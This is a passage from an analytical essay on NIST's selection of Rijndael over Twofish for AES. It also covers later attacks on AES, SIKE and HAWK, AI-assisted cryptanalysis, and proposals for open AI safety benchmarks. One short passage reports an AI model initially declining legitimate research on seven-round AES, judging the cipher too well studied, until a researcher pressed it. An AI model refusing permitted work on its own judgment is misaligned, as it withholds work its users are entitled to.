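| 256 bits | 14/9 = 1.56 | 14/9 = 1.56 | 14/7 = 2.00 |

On the most generous count, Rijndael with a 256-bit key reaches the team's own threshold without a single extra round.

Serpent and Twofish also look safer under the same rules. The best attack on Serpent with a 128-bit key breaks six rounds, which raises its safety factor to 5.33. NIST lists two attacks on six-round Twofish, but one needs related keys and the other takes as much work as trying every key, so on the strictest count nobody had broken even six rounds. Rijndael therefore has the smallest margin of the three whichever attacks count. Twofish also still offers more security for its speed than Rijndael, since seven rounds of Rijndael would take about 118 cycles in the timings above, compared with 77 for six rounds of Twofish. The choice of attacks mainly affects how worrying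 Rijndael's margin looks, because the cipher seems one good idea away from being broken at a safety factor of 1.11 but not at 1.67.

Nechvatal and colleagues considered the safety factor at length but declined to rely on it or any other single figure. One of their objections was that a cipher could score worse because it had attracted more attention. Rijndael had developed from an earlier cipher, Square, and its designers' work on Square had led to a six-round attack that other people could build on. A cipher with newer techniques would look safer simply because nobody had yet learned how to attack them. Schneier and colleagues had acknowledged this bias as the biggest problem with their definition, but they thought excluding some attacks as unfair would be even more arbitrary.

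Nechvatal and colleagues also doubted that rounds of different ciphers were comparable. Ciphers differ in how much work they do in each round, and Twofish takes two rounds to change as much of the block as Rijndael changes in one. Counting two Twofish rounds as one does not affect the safety factor, because it halves both the total number of rounds and the number broken. But it weakens the Twofish team's separate claim that Twofish had the strongest round of any finalist, which they based on attackers having broken only six rounds.

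More fundamentally, it was hard to tell what the attacks meant for the full ciphers. Nearly all needed more than a billion encryptions of messages chosen by the attacker, and many needed enormous memory. Nechvatal and colleagues thought most would be harder to carry out than an exhaustive search. A cipher might also be secure with ten rounds even if someone could break nine. They therefore used the number of rounds attacked as a first approximation and sorted the finalists into two broad grades. MARS, Serpent and Twofish appeared to have a "high" security margin, and RC6 and Rijndael an "adequate" one.

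The two sides also disagreed about why there were so few attacks on Twofish. Apart from the team's own work, NIST knew of no attacks on versions changed only by having fewer rounds. Schneier and colleagues said that people had tried and found nothing worth publishing, and joked that Twofish not only prevented attacks but "actively repelled them". They gave the example of Knudsen, who announced an attack on reduced versions at a workshop in New York in April 2000 and withdrew it two days later because it did not work. The team had also withdrawn one of its own results. The original Twofish submission described a nine-round attack that relied on related keys and on choosing part of the key, but the team later found that the best attack of this kind reached only six rounds.

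This is some evidence that Twofish was strong, since experts had worked on it and found very little. But it is also evidence that Twofish was hard to analyse, which means experts could have missed a real attack. Knudsen was one of the leading cryptanalysts in the competition, and the Twofish team knew the cipher better than anyone, yet both had published incorrect attacks on it.

### What eighteen rounds would have changed

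Rijndael's designers did not want more rounds and told NIST that the existing number gave a sufficient margin, but most of their rivals disagreed. Smid recalls a panel at the third conference where a representative of each finalist had to name the best cipher other than their own. Rijmen, representing Rijndael, chose RC6. The other four, including the Twofish team's representative, chose Rijndael, provided that it had at least 18 rounds.

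NIST left the number of rounds alone, for the practical reasons it gave for all five finalists. This mattered a great deal to Twofish. Encryption time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so Schneier and colleagues estimated that Rijndael with 18 rounds would be 80% slower than with ten. Multiplying some of the timings in NIST's report by 1.8 gives an idea of the effect:

| Test | Rijndael as submitted | Rijndael with 18 rounds (estimate) | Twofish |
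|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit processor, cycles per block | 237 | 427 | 282 |
| 64-bit processor, cycles per block | 168 | 302 | 205 |
| Smart card, encryption and key setup, thousands of cycles | 35 | 63 | 60 |
| Smart card protected against power analysis, thousands of cycles | 13.9 | 25.0 | 36.7 |

With 18 rounds, Rijndael would have been much slower than Twofish on both of the larger processors and would have matched it on one of the smart cards. It would still have been faster on the protected card and still needed little memory. NIST might have chosen it anyway, but the decision would have been much closer. The extra rounds would have slowed Rijndael less with 256-bit keys, since going from 14 rounds to 18 is an increase of only 29%.

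The Twofish team wanted NIST to compare ciphers at a similar level of security, and Twofish did very well on that basis. NIST instead compared the ciphers as submitted, so Rijndael got the full benefit of having fewer rounds.

### How the finalists compared on everything else

Nechvatal and colleagues wrote a profile of each finalist. Their main judgements were these:

| | MARS | RC6 | Rijndael | Serpent | Twofish |
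|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security margin | High | Adequate | Adequate | High | High |
| Encryption speed in software | Average | Above average, especially on 32-bit machines | Above average on most machines | Slowest | Average, varies by machine |
| Key setup in software | Average | Average | Fastest | Average | Slowest |
| Devices with little memory | Poor | Poor if the device must decrypt | Very good | Good | Suitable |
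| Speed in hardware | Below average | Average | Among the best | Among the best | Average |
| Protection from timing and power attacks | Most difficult | Most difficult | Among the easiest | Among the easiest | Somewhat difficult |
| Extra circuit area to add decryption, in one study | About 10% | About 10% | About 60% | About 100% | About 10% |
| Changing keys with few resources | Limited | Limited | Good | Good | Very good |
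| Running several steps at once | Limited | Limited | Excellent | Limited | Limited |

Twofish has no disastrous result in the table, but it comes first in only a few rows, while Rijndael is at or near the top in most. The Twofish team thought several of the comparisons were unfair to their cipher, and in some cases they had a point.

**Key setup.** Before a cipher can encrypt anything, it has to compute its subkeys, and Twofish also has to make its S-boxes. In one set of tests on a 32-bit processor, Rijndael and Twofish took about the same time to encrypt a block, 362 and 366 cycles. But Rijndael took 215 cycles to set up a 128-bit key for encryption, and Twofish took 8,520. This would make almost no difference to someone encrypting a one-megabyte file, which has 62,500 blocks. But a server using Twofish and changing keys every few blocks would spend most of its time on key setup.

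Schneier and colleagues objected that testers had compared key setup times using the Twofish setting that makes encryption as fast as possible and key setup as slow as possible. Nechvatal and colleagues confirm that the tests used this setting, called full keying. Twofish has several others. At the opposite extreme, a program calculates S-box values only when it needs them, so it starts quickly but encrypts more slowly. The published figures therefore made Twofish look worse than it would be in a program designed for frequent key changes. But programmers using Twofish had to choose between fast setup and fast encryption, while Rijndael provided both.

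In hardware, Twofish sometimes had the fastest key setup. One study of custom chips measured 16 nanoseconds for Twofish and 57 for Rijndael. Twofish can calculate its subkeys in any order, so a device can start decrypting with the last subkey, whereas Rijndael has to calculate all of its subkeys once before it can decrypt the first block.

In its summary of the software speed tests, NIST placed Twofish in the top group on 64-bit machines and signal processors, the middle group on 32-bit and 8-bit machines, and the bottom group in Java and on a 32-bit smart card chip. Rijndael was always in the top or middle group.

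Schneier and colleagues urged NIST to ignore small differences. They said that testers often hadn't used the best version of Twofish for the task, and that many had left out a trick that builds the subkeys directly into the program. Even without that trick, they wrote, Twofish was only 20% to 30% slower than the fastest ciphers. That was about right for some desktop processors, but on the smart card chip Twofish took 19,274 cycles, compared with 7,086 for Rijndael.

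This stemmed from a disagreement about who would write the programs. Schneier and colleagues expected programmers to use every available trick wherever speed mattered. Nechvatal and colleagues left out studies that had heavily optimised a single finalist, because they could not tell whether the other ciphers would have gained as much from the same effort. They also doubted that many users would find such work worthwhile. Their approach favoured ciphers that ran well in a straightforward program, so Twofish's flexibility counted for less.

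**Hardware.** Twofish encrypts and decrypts in similar ways, so a chip could use most of the same circuits for both. In one study that put both encryption and decryption on a reprogrammable chip, Rijndael was nearly twice as fast as Twofish but took up almost three times the space, so Twofish processed about 44% more data for each unit of space. Twofish did much worse in studies that built only encryption or aimed for the highest possible speed. In one of them, Rijndael was about five times as fast. NIST rated Twofish "average" overall, but it was excellent for small devices that both encrypt and decrypt, and mediocre where only speed mattered.

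**Protection from power analysis.** Masking is one way to protect a smart card against attackers who measure its power use. It combines the data with random numbers before each calculation and removes them afterwards, so the power use no longer follows the real data. Masking is easy for XOR and lookup tables, which are all that Rijndael needs. It is harder for addition, which Twofish uses in every round, because bits carry over from one position to the next.

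The Twofish team considered the whole comparison irrelevant. They argued that protection belonged in the hardware, and pointed out that many DES devices were easy to attack even though DES uses only simple operations. Nechvatal and colleagues accepted that vulnerability depended on the device as well as the cipher, but they still wanted to know what protection would cost. They cited a study that had measured it:

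| | Cycles without masking | Cycles with masking | Working memory without masking | Working memory with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 7,086 | 13,867 | 52 bytes | 326 bytes |
| Twofish | 19,274 | 36,694 | 60 bytes | 696 bytes |
| RC6 | 5,964 | 46,282 | 232 bytes | 284 bytes |

Masking roughly doubled the time for both Rijndael and Twofish, so Twofish's use of addition did not make it any slower relative to Rijndael. But Twofish was already much slower on this chip, and with masking it needed more than twice as much memory as Rijndael. RC6 suffered far more, going from the fastest of the three without masking to the slowest with it. NIST was confident that lookup tables were safe from timing attacks, but later attacks on AES software showed otherwise.

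**Simplicity.** Some commenters criticised Twofish as too complex to analyse properly in the time available, citing the difficulty of differential cryptanalysis. Rijndael combines subkeys with the data only by XOR, so an XOR difference between two messages passes through that step unchanged and the analysis is fairly exact. Twofish uses both XOR and addition, so analysts have to rely more on estimates. Analysts also like to experiment on miniature versions of a cipher. These are easy to make for Rijndael, but one analyst found it difficult to make a realistic one for Twofish.

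Schneier and colleagues replied that simple ciphers were often the easiest to break. Attackers had got furthest with Rijndael and RC6, the simplest finalists, and several attacks on Rijndael directly exploited its orderly arrangement of bytes. Schneier's team thought a good cipher needed "some math and some muddle". The mathematics in Twofish let its designers prove that certain attacks would fail, and the muddle stopped attackers from exploiting the mathematics. The team added that Twofish was simple enough for a cryptanalyst to understand from one diagram.

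Nechvatal and colleagues did not take a firm side on simplicity, noting that people could not agree on what it was. Many commenters called MARS complicated, but one programmer needed fewer lines of code to implement it than to implement Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish. They did think a simple design might make the analysis done during the competition easier to trust. This helps explain how NIST could be comfortable with Rijndael's smaller security margin. Analysts had a good idea of where the attacks on Rijndael stopped and why. Twofish's margin appeared larger, but the estimate was less certain. Serpent had both a simple structure and a large margin, so simplicity alone cannot explain why NIST preferred Rijndael.

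The most specific criticism of Twofish's security concerned key separation, the way the cipher divides up its key. With a 128-bit key, the S-boxes depend on only 64 bits of information derived from the key, so Twofish can be seen as a collection of 2<sup>64</sup> different ciphers, each with 64 bits of key left over. Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy described this property in 1999. If an attacker could first identify which cipher was in use and then search for the rest of the key, each stage might take about 2<sup>64</sup> steps. The total would be about 2<sup>65</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for trying every key.

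The attack on MAGENTA had worked because an attacker could test a guess at half the key without knowing the other half. Nobody found such a test for Twofish, even for a version with fewer rounds. Schneier and colleagues said that nearly every cipher had a similar property and that two years of work had not produced an attack. The team had also accepted this property as a compromise, because if the S-boxes had depended on all 128 bits, they would have had to remove rounds to keep the cipher fast enough.

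Rijndael faced an equally speculative criticism. One commenter worried that the formula for its S-box was too simple, with only nine terms where a random table of the same size would have far more. If five rounds of the cipher had a formula with only about a million terms, an attacker might recover the key by solving a very large system of equations. Nobody had shown that such a formula existed. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that such observations about either cipher had not played a significant role in the decision. Key separation is therefore a poor explanation for why Twofish lost, although it appears in nearly every summary of Twofish's weaknesses in NIST's report.

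### What decided it

Conference attendees were asked for their opinions twice. Smid gives the results from Rome in March 1999, when participants said which of the fifteen candidates should become finalists. The figures for the third conference, in New York in April 2000, are less reliable because they come from *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*, a mailing-list post that took them from Wikipedia.

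| | Rome: for | Rome: against | New York: for | New York: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 77 | 1 | 86 | 10 |
| Serpent | 52 | 7 | 59 | 7 |
| Twofish | 64 | 3 | 31 | 21 |
| RC6 | 79 | 6 | 23 | 37 |
| MARS | 58 | 6 | 13 | 84 |

In comments written a month after the New York conference, Schneier and the Twofish team said they thought that people who cared most about security had voted for Serpent and people who cared most about speed had voted for Rijndael. They presented Twofish as a middle option with the advantages of both. That had been a good position in Rome, where participants could support several candidates for the next round, but by New York it seems to have left Twofish as many people's second choice. The New York poll was unofficial, and there is no evidence that NIST followed it, but NIST also chose Rijndael.

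Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that all five finalists appeared to offer adequate security, that any of them could serve well as AES, and that none was outstandingly better than the rest. They chose Rijndael because it ran well in both hardware and software, set up keys quickly, needed little memory, was relatively easy to protect from power and timing attacks, and could take advantage of processors that carry out several operations at once. Smid also names Rijndael's consistently good performance as a significant factor.

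NIST's decision makes most sense if security stopped mattering once a cipher was good enough, though NIST never said so. The call for candidates had put security first, but if NIST had simply wanted the largest security margin, it would have chosen Serpent, which had a higher safety factor than Twofish and a simpler design. Instead it treated security as a test that all five finalists had passed, and chose among them on the other criteria. Twofish's extra margin therefore helped it little, while its slow key setup and uneven speed counted against it. NIST had refused to give the criteria fixed weights, so nobody can calculate how much each weakness mattered.

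AES had to protect data for decades, and nobody could add rounds to every existing device if attacks improved. That was a good reason to accept lower performance for a larger security margin from the start. On the other hand, a standard that is too slow or too big for cheap devices may leave their users with weaker encryption or none. NIST expected everything from smart cards to large servers to use AES and could not predict which machines would matter most in thirty years, so it highly valued a cipher that did well on all of them.

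Schneier (2000) accepted the result. Two weeks after the announcement, he wrote in his newsletter that he was disappointed, but that NIST had been "honest, open, and fair" and had done an impossible job well. He added that some people might disagree with how it had weighted the criteria, but nobody could fault the process. He noted that Rijndael was not the most secure choice and predicted that within five years someone would find an academic attack on it, one faster than trying every key but useless in practice. He did not think any attack would ever let someone read data encrypted with it.

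This was a much milder judgement than his team's in May, when it called Rijndael an unacceptable risk without extra rounds. NIST had not added any, yet in October Schneier saw no risk in using it to encrypt data. The statements differ partly because in May the team wanted a standard that would resist even academic attacks, since it feared the disruption one might cause, while in October Schneier was telling his readers whether their data would be safe. But the change also suggests that the safety factor had made the practical danger sound greater than the team believed it was.

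NIST did not name Twofish an official runner-up. It said only that if someone found a serious attack on Rijndael, it would consider whether the other finalists resisted that attack. Twofish remained free for anyone to use, and encryption programs such as GnuPG and VeraCrypt offer it alongside AES.

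## Did the open process choose well?

Nechvatal and colleagues expected AES to serve for at least thirty years. It has now served for twenty-five, and nobody has published a practical way to break the full cipher. The most serious attacks exploited the programs that run AES. NIST had considered this kind of attack and thought it harmless to Rijndael.

### Twenty-five years of AES

Smid reports that the first AES product passed NIST's validation tests within four months of the standard's publication. By about 2020, NIST had validated more than 5,770 AES implementations, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over thirty years. These figures are better evidence of demand than of quality, since any of the finalists would probably have spread with the US government's backing.

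NSA's 2003 decision to approve AES for classified information is better evidence, because the agency was trusting the country's own secrets to a standard NIST had intended for unclassified data. NSA allowed any key length for information up to the SECRET level and required 192-bit or 256-bit keys for TOP SECRET. It also insisted on reviewing each product first.

NIST also paid for a 2018 study of the economic benefits of AES. Among the 74 organisations that gave usable figures, benefits were about 29 times the cost of the AES programme. Extrapolating to whole industries raised the ratio to almost 2,000 and the net benefit to $250 billion. Neither ratio measures the gain from choosing Rijndael over Twofish, which would have brought many of the same benefits.

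Cryptographers have found two notable attacks on full AES, both of the academic kind that Schneier predicted in 2000. He expected one within five years, but the first took nine. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich described an attack on all 14 rounds of the 256-bit version that takes about 2<sup>99.5</sup> steps, and a slower one on the 192-bit version. Both are related-key attacks, which do not work against well-designed systems that choose their keys at random. Even the faster attack needs far too many steps to carry out. It does not work on the 128-bit version, so by this measure the version with the longest key is the weakest. The Twofish team included related-key attacks in its safety factors, so by its rules Rijndael's safety factor with a 256-bit key is now 1.

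In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the biclique attack, which needs no related keys. It still effectively tests every key, but saves work by sharing parts of the calculation between keys. For a 128-bit key, this cuts the work from 2<sup>128</sup> to about 2<sup>126.1</sup> steps, so a search that would have taken four billion years would take a little over one billion.

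Apart from the biclique attack, the best published attacks on 128-bit AES still reached only seven of its ten rounds in mid-2026, as they had in 2000. A seven-round attack published in July 2026 needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, about eight million times fewer than the one known in 2000, but still far more than anyone could collect. Rijndael's modest security margin has therefore lasted better than the Twofish team feared. Nobody has published a practical attack on full Twofish or Serpent either, so Rijndael's record does not make it the best choice. NIST's judgment that any of the five finalists would be secure enough has been right so far.

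### The timing attacks NIST ruled out

NIST chose Rijndael partly because it seemed easy to protect from timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from how long encryption takes. Fast AES programs for ordinary processors consist largely of table lookups. According to Bernstein, both NIST and Rijndael's designers said that table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks".

The claim depended on a processor taking equally long to fetch any entry in a table. But processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching anything else takes longer. At the start of AES encryption, the program combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and uses the result to choose a table entry, so the lookup time depends partly on the key. An attacker who knows the messages can average the timings of many encryptions to work out the key bytes.

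Bernstein (2005) announced that he had extracted a complete AES key in this way from a server on another computer. The server ran AES code from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, called the result "pretty alarming" but noted that the server was somewhat artificial, because it reported its own encryption times. On a typical server, the attacker would need more requests to average out other delays. In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein published measurements from five processors, made by AMD, Intel, IBM and Sun, to show that the problem affected more than one machine.

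Extra rounds would not have helped. They make it harder to work backwards from the ciphertext to the key, but a timing attacker gets information from the calculation itself. The first round's lookups reveal the same information however many rounds follow. Choosing Twofish would not have helped either, since its fast implementations also look up table entries at positions that depend on the key. Serpent would have been safer, because programmers can replace its small tables with a fixed sequence of logical operations.

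NIST had compared the finalists' resistance to timing attacks. Finney recalled that other ciphers had lost marks for uneven running times, but that nobody had thought cache delays would matter so much. In 1998, though, four of Twofish's designers had suggested that attackers might exploit cache behaviour in ciphers with large tables, such as Blowfish, CAST and Khufu. Nobody turned this idea into an attack on an AES candidate before NIST decided.

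NIST's criteria therefore covered timing, but the comparison relied on a false assumption about processors, which made Rijndael look better than ciphers whose weaknesses NIST did recognise. Publishing the assumption gave outsiders a chance to correct it, but they would have had to test something that both the designers and NIST considered settled. Many newer processors have built-in AES instructions, so programs running on them no longer need the tables. Bernstein nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the mistake was still causing security problems.

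### Speed after the competition

AES turned out to be too slow for some cheap phones. According to Bernstein, Android required storage encryption from 2015 but exempted devices on which AES ran at 50 megabytes per second or less. In 2019 Google began encrypting such devices with Adiantum, a method built on a different cipher. On a processor used in more than a billion smartphones, Adiantum decrypted 112 megabytes per second, compared with 20 for AES with a 256-bit key.

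With 18 rounds instead of 14, AES would have run at only about 16 megabytes per second on that processor. This supports NIST's concern about speed and shows how much the larger margin the Twofish team wanted would have slowed AES.

Bernstein, however, doubts that the competition measured speed well enough to base a choice on it. Biham reported that Rijndael took 1,276 cycles per block on a Pentium processor, while the Twofish team reported 320 for Rijndael, probably because the team had a better program. CRYPTON was faster than Rijndael in NIST's tests, but slower according to the Twofish team's figures.

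This may have disadvantaged Serpent most. NIST left out Serpent's fastest programs because they had taken 1,000 hours of automated searching to find and might not work as well on other machines. Bernstein argues that people would easily put that much effort into a worldwide standard. He counts about 201 basic bit operations per bit of data for all 32 rounds of Serpent, close to the best known count for ten-round Rijndael. Rijndael was still faster in ordinary software, where processors could do its table lookups with existing instructions. In hardware, though, Serpent's much larger security margin might not have made it much slower.

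### What surviving a competition proves

NIST chose Rijndael 14 months after naming the finalists, and the public had only nine of those months to comment. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptographic algorithms, thought the work on the finalists' security had been "very limited". Bernstein reports that NESSIE compared this work with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. The comparison is rough because IBM was also designing DES. Nechvatal and colleagues, writing for NIST, acknowledged that judging the security of any unbroken cipher was "largely guesswork".

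Bernstein has a simple model of the risk that remains. Let *p*(*M*) be the probability that someone publishes a break of a new design within *M* months, and *p*(∞) the probability that someone ever does. Suppose that a competition lasts 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the designs that nobody has broken. Every design falls into one of these groups:

| Group | Probability |
|---|---|
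| Someone breaks it within 36 months | *p*(36) |
| It is breakable, but nobody breaks it in time | *p*(∞) − *p*(36) |
| It is secure | 1 − *p*(∞) |

The competition eliminates the designs that someone breaks in time. The survivors make up 1 − *p*(36) of the original field, so the probability that the winner is breakable is:

(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) / (1 − *p*(36))

This is the fraction of survivors that are breakable. In Bernstein's example, cryptographers have made 1,000 proposals. Attackers break 100 within 36 months and another ten over the following twelve years. That leaves 900 survivors at the 36-month mark, at least ten of them breakable, so the risk is at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. Bernstein contrasts this with the chance of picking a weak key, which cryptographers take trouble over even though it may be as small as 2<sup>−64</sup>.

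The figures are invented, and the model assumes that designs fail independently and that the public eventually finds every attack. The problem does not depend on the exact numbers, because analysts can prove that a cipher is weak by finding an attack, but a cipher with no published attack may still be weak. With more time they catch more of the breakable designs, but they can never know that none are left.

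Real competitions also do not choose at random. If organisers choose the fastest survivor, the relevant risk is that of fast designs, which could be higher than average. Suppose that half of Bernstein's 1,000 proposals are fast and account for 60 of the early breaks and eight of the late ones. A fast survivor then has a risk of 8/440, or 1.8%, compared with 2/460, or 0.4%, for a slow one. Bernstein gives no such figures and says that real data might show the opposite. A fast cipher also leaves room for more rounds, but NIST added none when it chose Rijndael.

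Bernstein also questions how much extra scrutiny competitions provide. They attract cryptanalysts, but also new designs that few people have the skills to analyse. eSTREAM, a European competition for ciphers that encrypt data as a continuous stream, selected eight winners in 2008. Researchers then broke one of them, F-FCSR, and the organisers removed it within five months.

### Late breaks: SIKE and HAWK

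SIKE survived much longer. It let two computers agree on a secret key and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It entered NIST's competition for such methods in 2017, and its underlying scheme, SIDH, dated from 2011. In 2022, after 55 months of competition, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round and called it attractive for its small keys and ciphertexts. Two groups then broke it independently. Breaking its largest version was supposed to require 2<sup>256</sup> steps, but one implementation of the attack took 11 seconds.

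In Bernstein's model, a 36-month competition would have counted SIKE as a survivor. Some experts had warned about it, but nobody had turned the warnings into an attack. After SIKE was broken, participants in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's public forum, discussed changing the scheme to block the attack. One of them, arguing that "attacks always get better, never worse", cautioned that further analysis might defeat the repair too.

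In 2026 an AI model found a weakness in another candidate, HAWK, before NIST had standardised it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who signed a message and whether anyone has changed it. On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine. NIST liked HAWK's performance but was cautious about its security. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson, 2026), a post on NIST's forum, quoted NIST's remark that HAWK and another candidate had "relatively novel security assumptions".

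HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a lattice in disguised form, and an attacker who finds certain short steps between its points can recover a working secret key. The work needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the lattice, a way of mapping it onto itself, could at least halve the number of dimensions. This would halve HAWK's security in bits, but nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

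Before anyone did, four researchers announced a different and apparently much more serious attack on 25 June 2026. They argued that recovering a HAWK key would take only polynomial time, so larger keys would offer little protection, but they had not tested some of their assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using two AI models to program the attack over 48 hours. The step he was testing succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK, and in none of 51 attempts when he doubled the size. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published his analysis on 5 July.

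Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the extra symmetry that same summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, reports that this took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person overseeing the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, gives the technical details. The attack finds the symmetry using only the public key, and most of the mathematics it uses was already known.

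| Version | Size of the hard problem before | Size after | Estimated cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 211 | 129 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

Sizes are in dimensions, and the work needed to attack the two larger versions is in logic gates, the basic operations of a computer chip. By these estimates, the two proposed versions lost 28% and 37% of their security in bits, although Anthropic wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. Both remained impractical to attack. The program does break HAWK-256, which the designers had provided for cryptanalysts to practise on. According to The Hacker News, this should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

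The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July. Doubling its parameters would have restored the lost security but made the scheme uncompetitive. On NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page, last updated on 13 October 2026, HAWK is the only one of the nine candidates marked as withdrawn.

This was a success for the competition, since NIST had not standardised HAWK and could drop it without replacing any products. But the scheme had passed two rounds of expert review, and a published paper had described how useful an extra symmetry would be to an attacker. Bernstein suggests that organisers keep a list of attacks that experts consider possible but have not explored, which for HAWK would have included the attack that worked.

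### AI attacks on AES and other ciphers

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to attack AES with a 128-bit key, reduced from ten rounds to seven. The model at first declined to search for something new, on the grounds that people had already studied AES too thoroughly. A researcher urged it to keep trying, and three days later it found the main idea for the attack.

The attack improves the meet-in-the-middle method, in which the attacker stores partial results in a huge table and looks for matches from the other end of the cipher. At one stage, the earlier version had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the work.

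This attack also cost about $100,000 in computing. It needs far too many messages to threaten AES users, and nobody can run it in full. The Hacker News explains that Anthropic tested the complete method on a much smaller cipher, measured parts of it on real AES, and estimated the total from those measurements. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the result. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the program either recovers a working key or fails. If AI systems can produce complicated attacks in days, organisers may need more help checking attacks than finding them.

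Results from CryptanalysisBench came out at about the same time. This set of 191 tasks, drawn mainly from four NIST competitions, tests how well AI models can attack cryptographic designs. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, reproduces the summary. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the designs with known practical attacks, as well as six to twelve full-strength designs with no known practical break. One model found a design flaw in SpoC, a cipher for authenticated encryption, that apparently nobody had noticed.

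Saarinen's own experiments with AI led to a new attack on some versions of McEliece, a public-key encryption system. In a public contest that ended in 2024, the hardest challenge anyone solved was labelled 83. By August 2026 he had solved five harder ones, including one labelled 252 that took about six minutes on a laptop. The labels measure the work of a very crude search, so they make the achievement look larger than it is. The attack depends on particular parameters and does not break Classic McEliece, the version now in an international standard.

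Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the failed attack on HAWK, told NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every system humans have designed. In Bernstein's model, faster analysis makes future winners safer because more of the breakable designs fail before a competition ends. But it doesn't repair designs that earlier competitions approved, and it may expose any hidden weaknesses in them sooner.

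So far, AES has held up much better than HAWK. For similar computing costs, the same model weakened HAWK enough to end its candidacy but only sped up a known attack on AES, without extending it to an eighth round. Twenty-five years of public analysis may have left less to find in AES. But the two designs also differ greatly. HAWK depends on a structured mathematical problem, where one overlooked symmetry can do great damage, while a block cipher scrambles data in ways that leave fewer such patterns to exploit.

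## Has anyone tried to choose AI safety benchmarks by open call?

Nobody seems to have published a plan for choosing AI safety benchmarks by the whole AES process, with criteria settled in advance, rival candidates, public attack, elimination in rounds and a reasoned choice of one winner. A few people have mentioned NIST's work on encryption in passing as a model for AI evaluation. The partial counterparts are a prize competition, an open collection of tasks, a benchmark built by a consortium, and a proposal for a European standards body.

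### Proposals that point to NIST's encryption standards

The most direct comparison with AES is one sentence in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written by an unnamed policy fellow in about mid-2025. The memo proposed expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing group, from a budget of $10 million a year to between $67 million and $155 million. The larger centre would test models for dangerous capabilities, warn the president of emergencies and carry out safety research. That research would include establishing rigorous safety benchmarks, "following the model of NIST's successful encryption standards", to give industry confidence. The memo did not explain who would submit benchmarks, who would attack them or how the centre would choose.

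Jake Taylor, who set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, develops the comparison further. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he asks CAISI to publish a set of evaluations for the most capable models, alongside the government's classified tests. The set would begin with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Taylor expects critics to object that a published test shows adversaries what to evade, and he replies that cryptography settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust NIST's new quantum-resistant standards because NIST developed them in the open.

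That answer is only partly convincing, because a published test has no equivalent of the secret key that protects a published cipher. Taylor wants engineers who work alongside the AI companies' own teams to build the evaluations, and he wants federal agencies to require the results when they buy AI systems. He does not ask for a competition. His precedent for the purchasing rule is the programme under which NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995, which is relevant to how a standard spreads once it exists but offers little guidance on how to choose one.

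Other organisations want NIST or the government to do more about evaluations, but they don't use AES as a model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, drew on examples from medicine and aviation when it urged NIST to define terms such as "benchmarking" and "red-teaming", issue guidance on what evaluators should report, and lead the development of international standards. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that governments should commission benchmarks, since a few committed people can launch an influential one for far less than it costs to train a leading model. NIST now invites outsiders to submit private datasets and tasks that it will use to test models.

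Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks NIST's success with encryption is a poor guide to the rest of its work. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) traces the agency's attempts to standardise computing after Congress gave it that job in 1965. NIST issued 27 federal standards in the first decade and 97 in the second, on subjects from magnetic tape to programming languages, and has since withdrawn nearly all of its computing standards. In 1976 it published detailed guidelines on how to document software. Six years later it held a workshop on them and admitted that many software users had never heard of them. Most commenters thought that nobody could usefully standardise documentation.

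Choi considers encryption the exception because a cipher performs a single mathematical function. People can compare the strength and speed of ciphers numerically, so NIST can hold an open competition, choose a winner and later check that products implement it correctly. Good software practice has no such definite measures. Choi adds that the encryption standards also benefited from the unusual public attention drawn by the NSA's repeated interventions. NIST's recent frameworks for managing AI risk are voluntary and avoid concrete metrics, which Choi takes as the agency's own judgement of how far software can be standardised.

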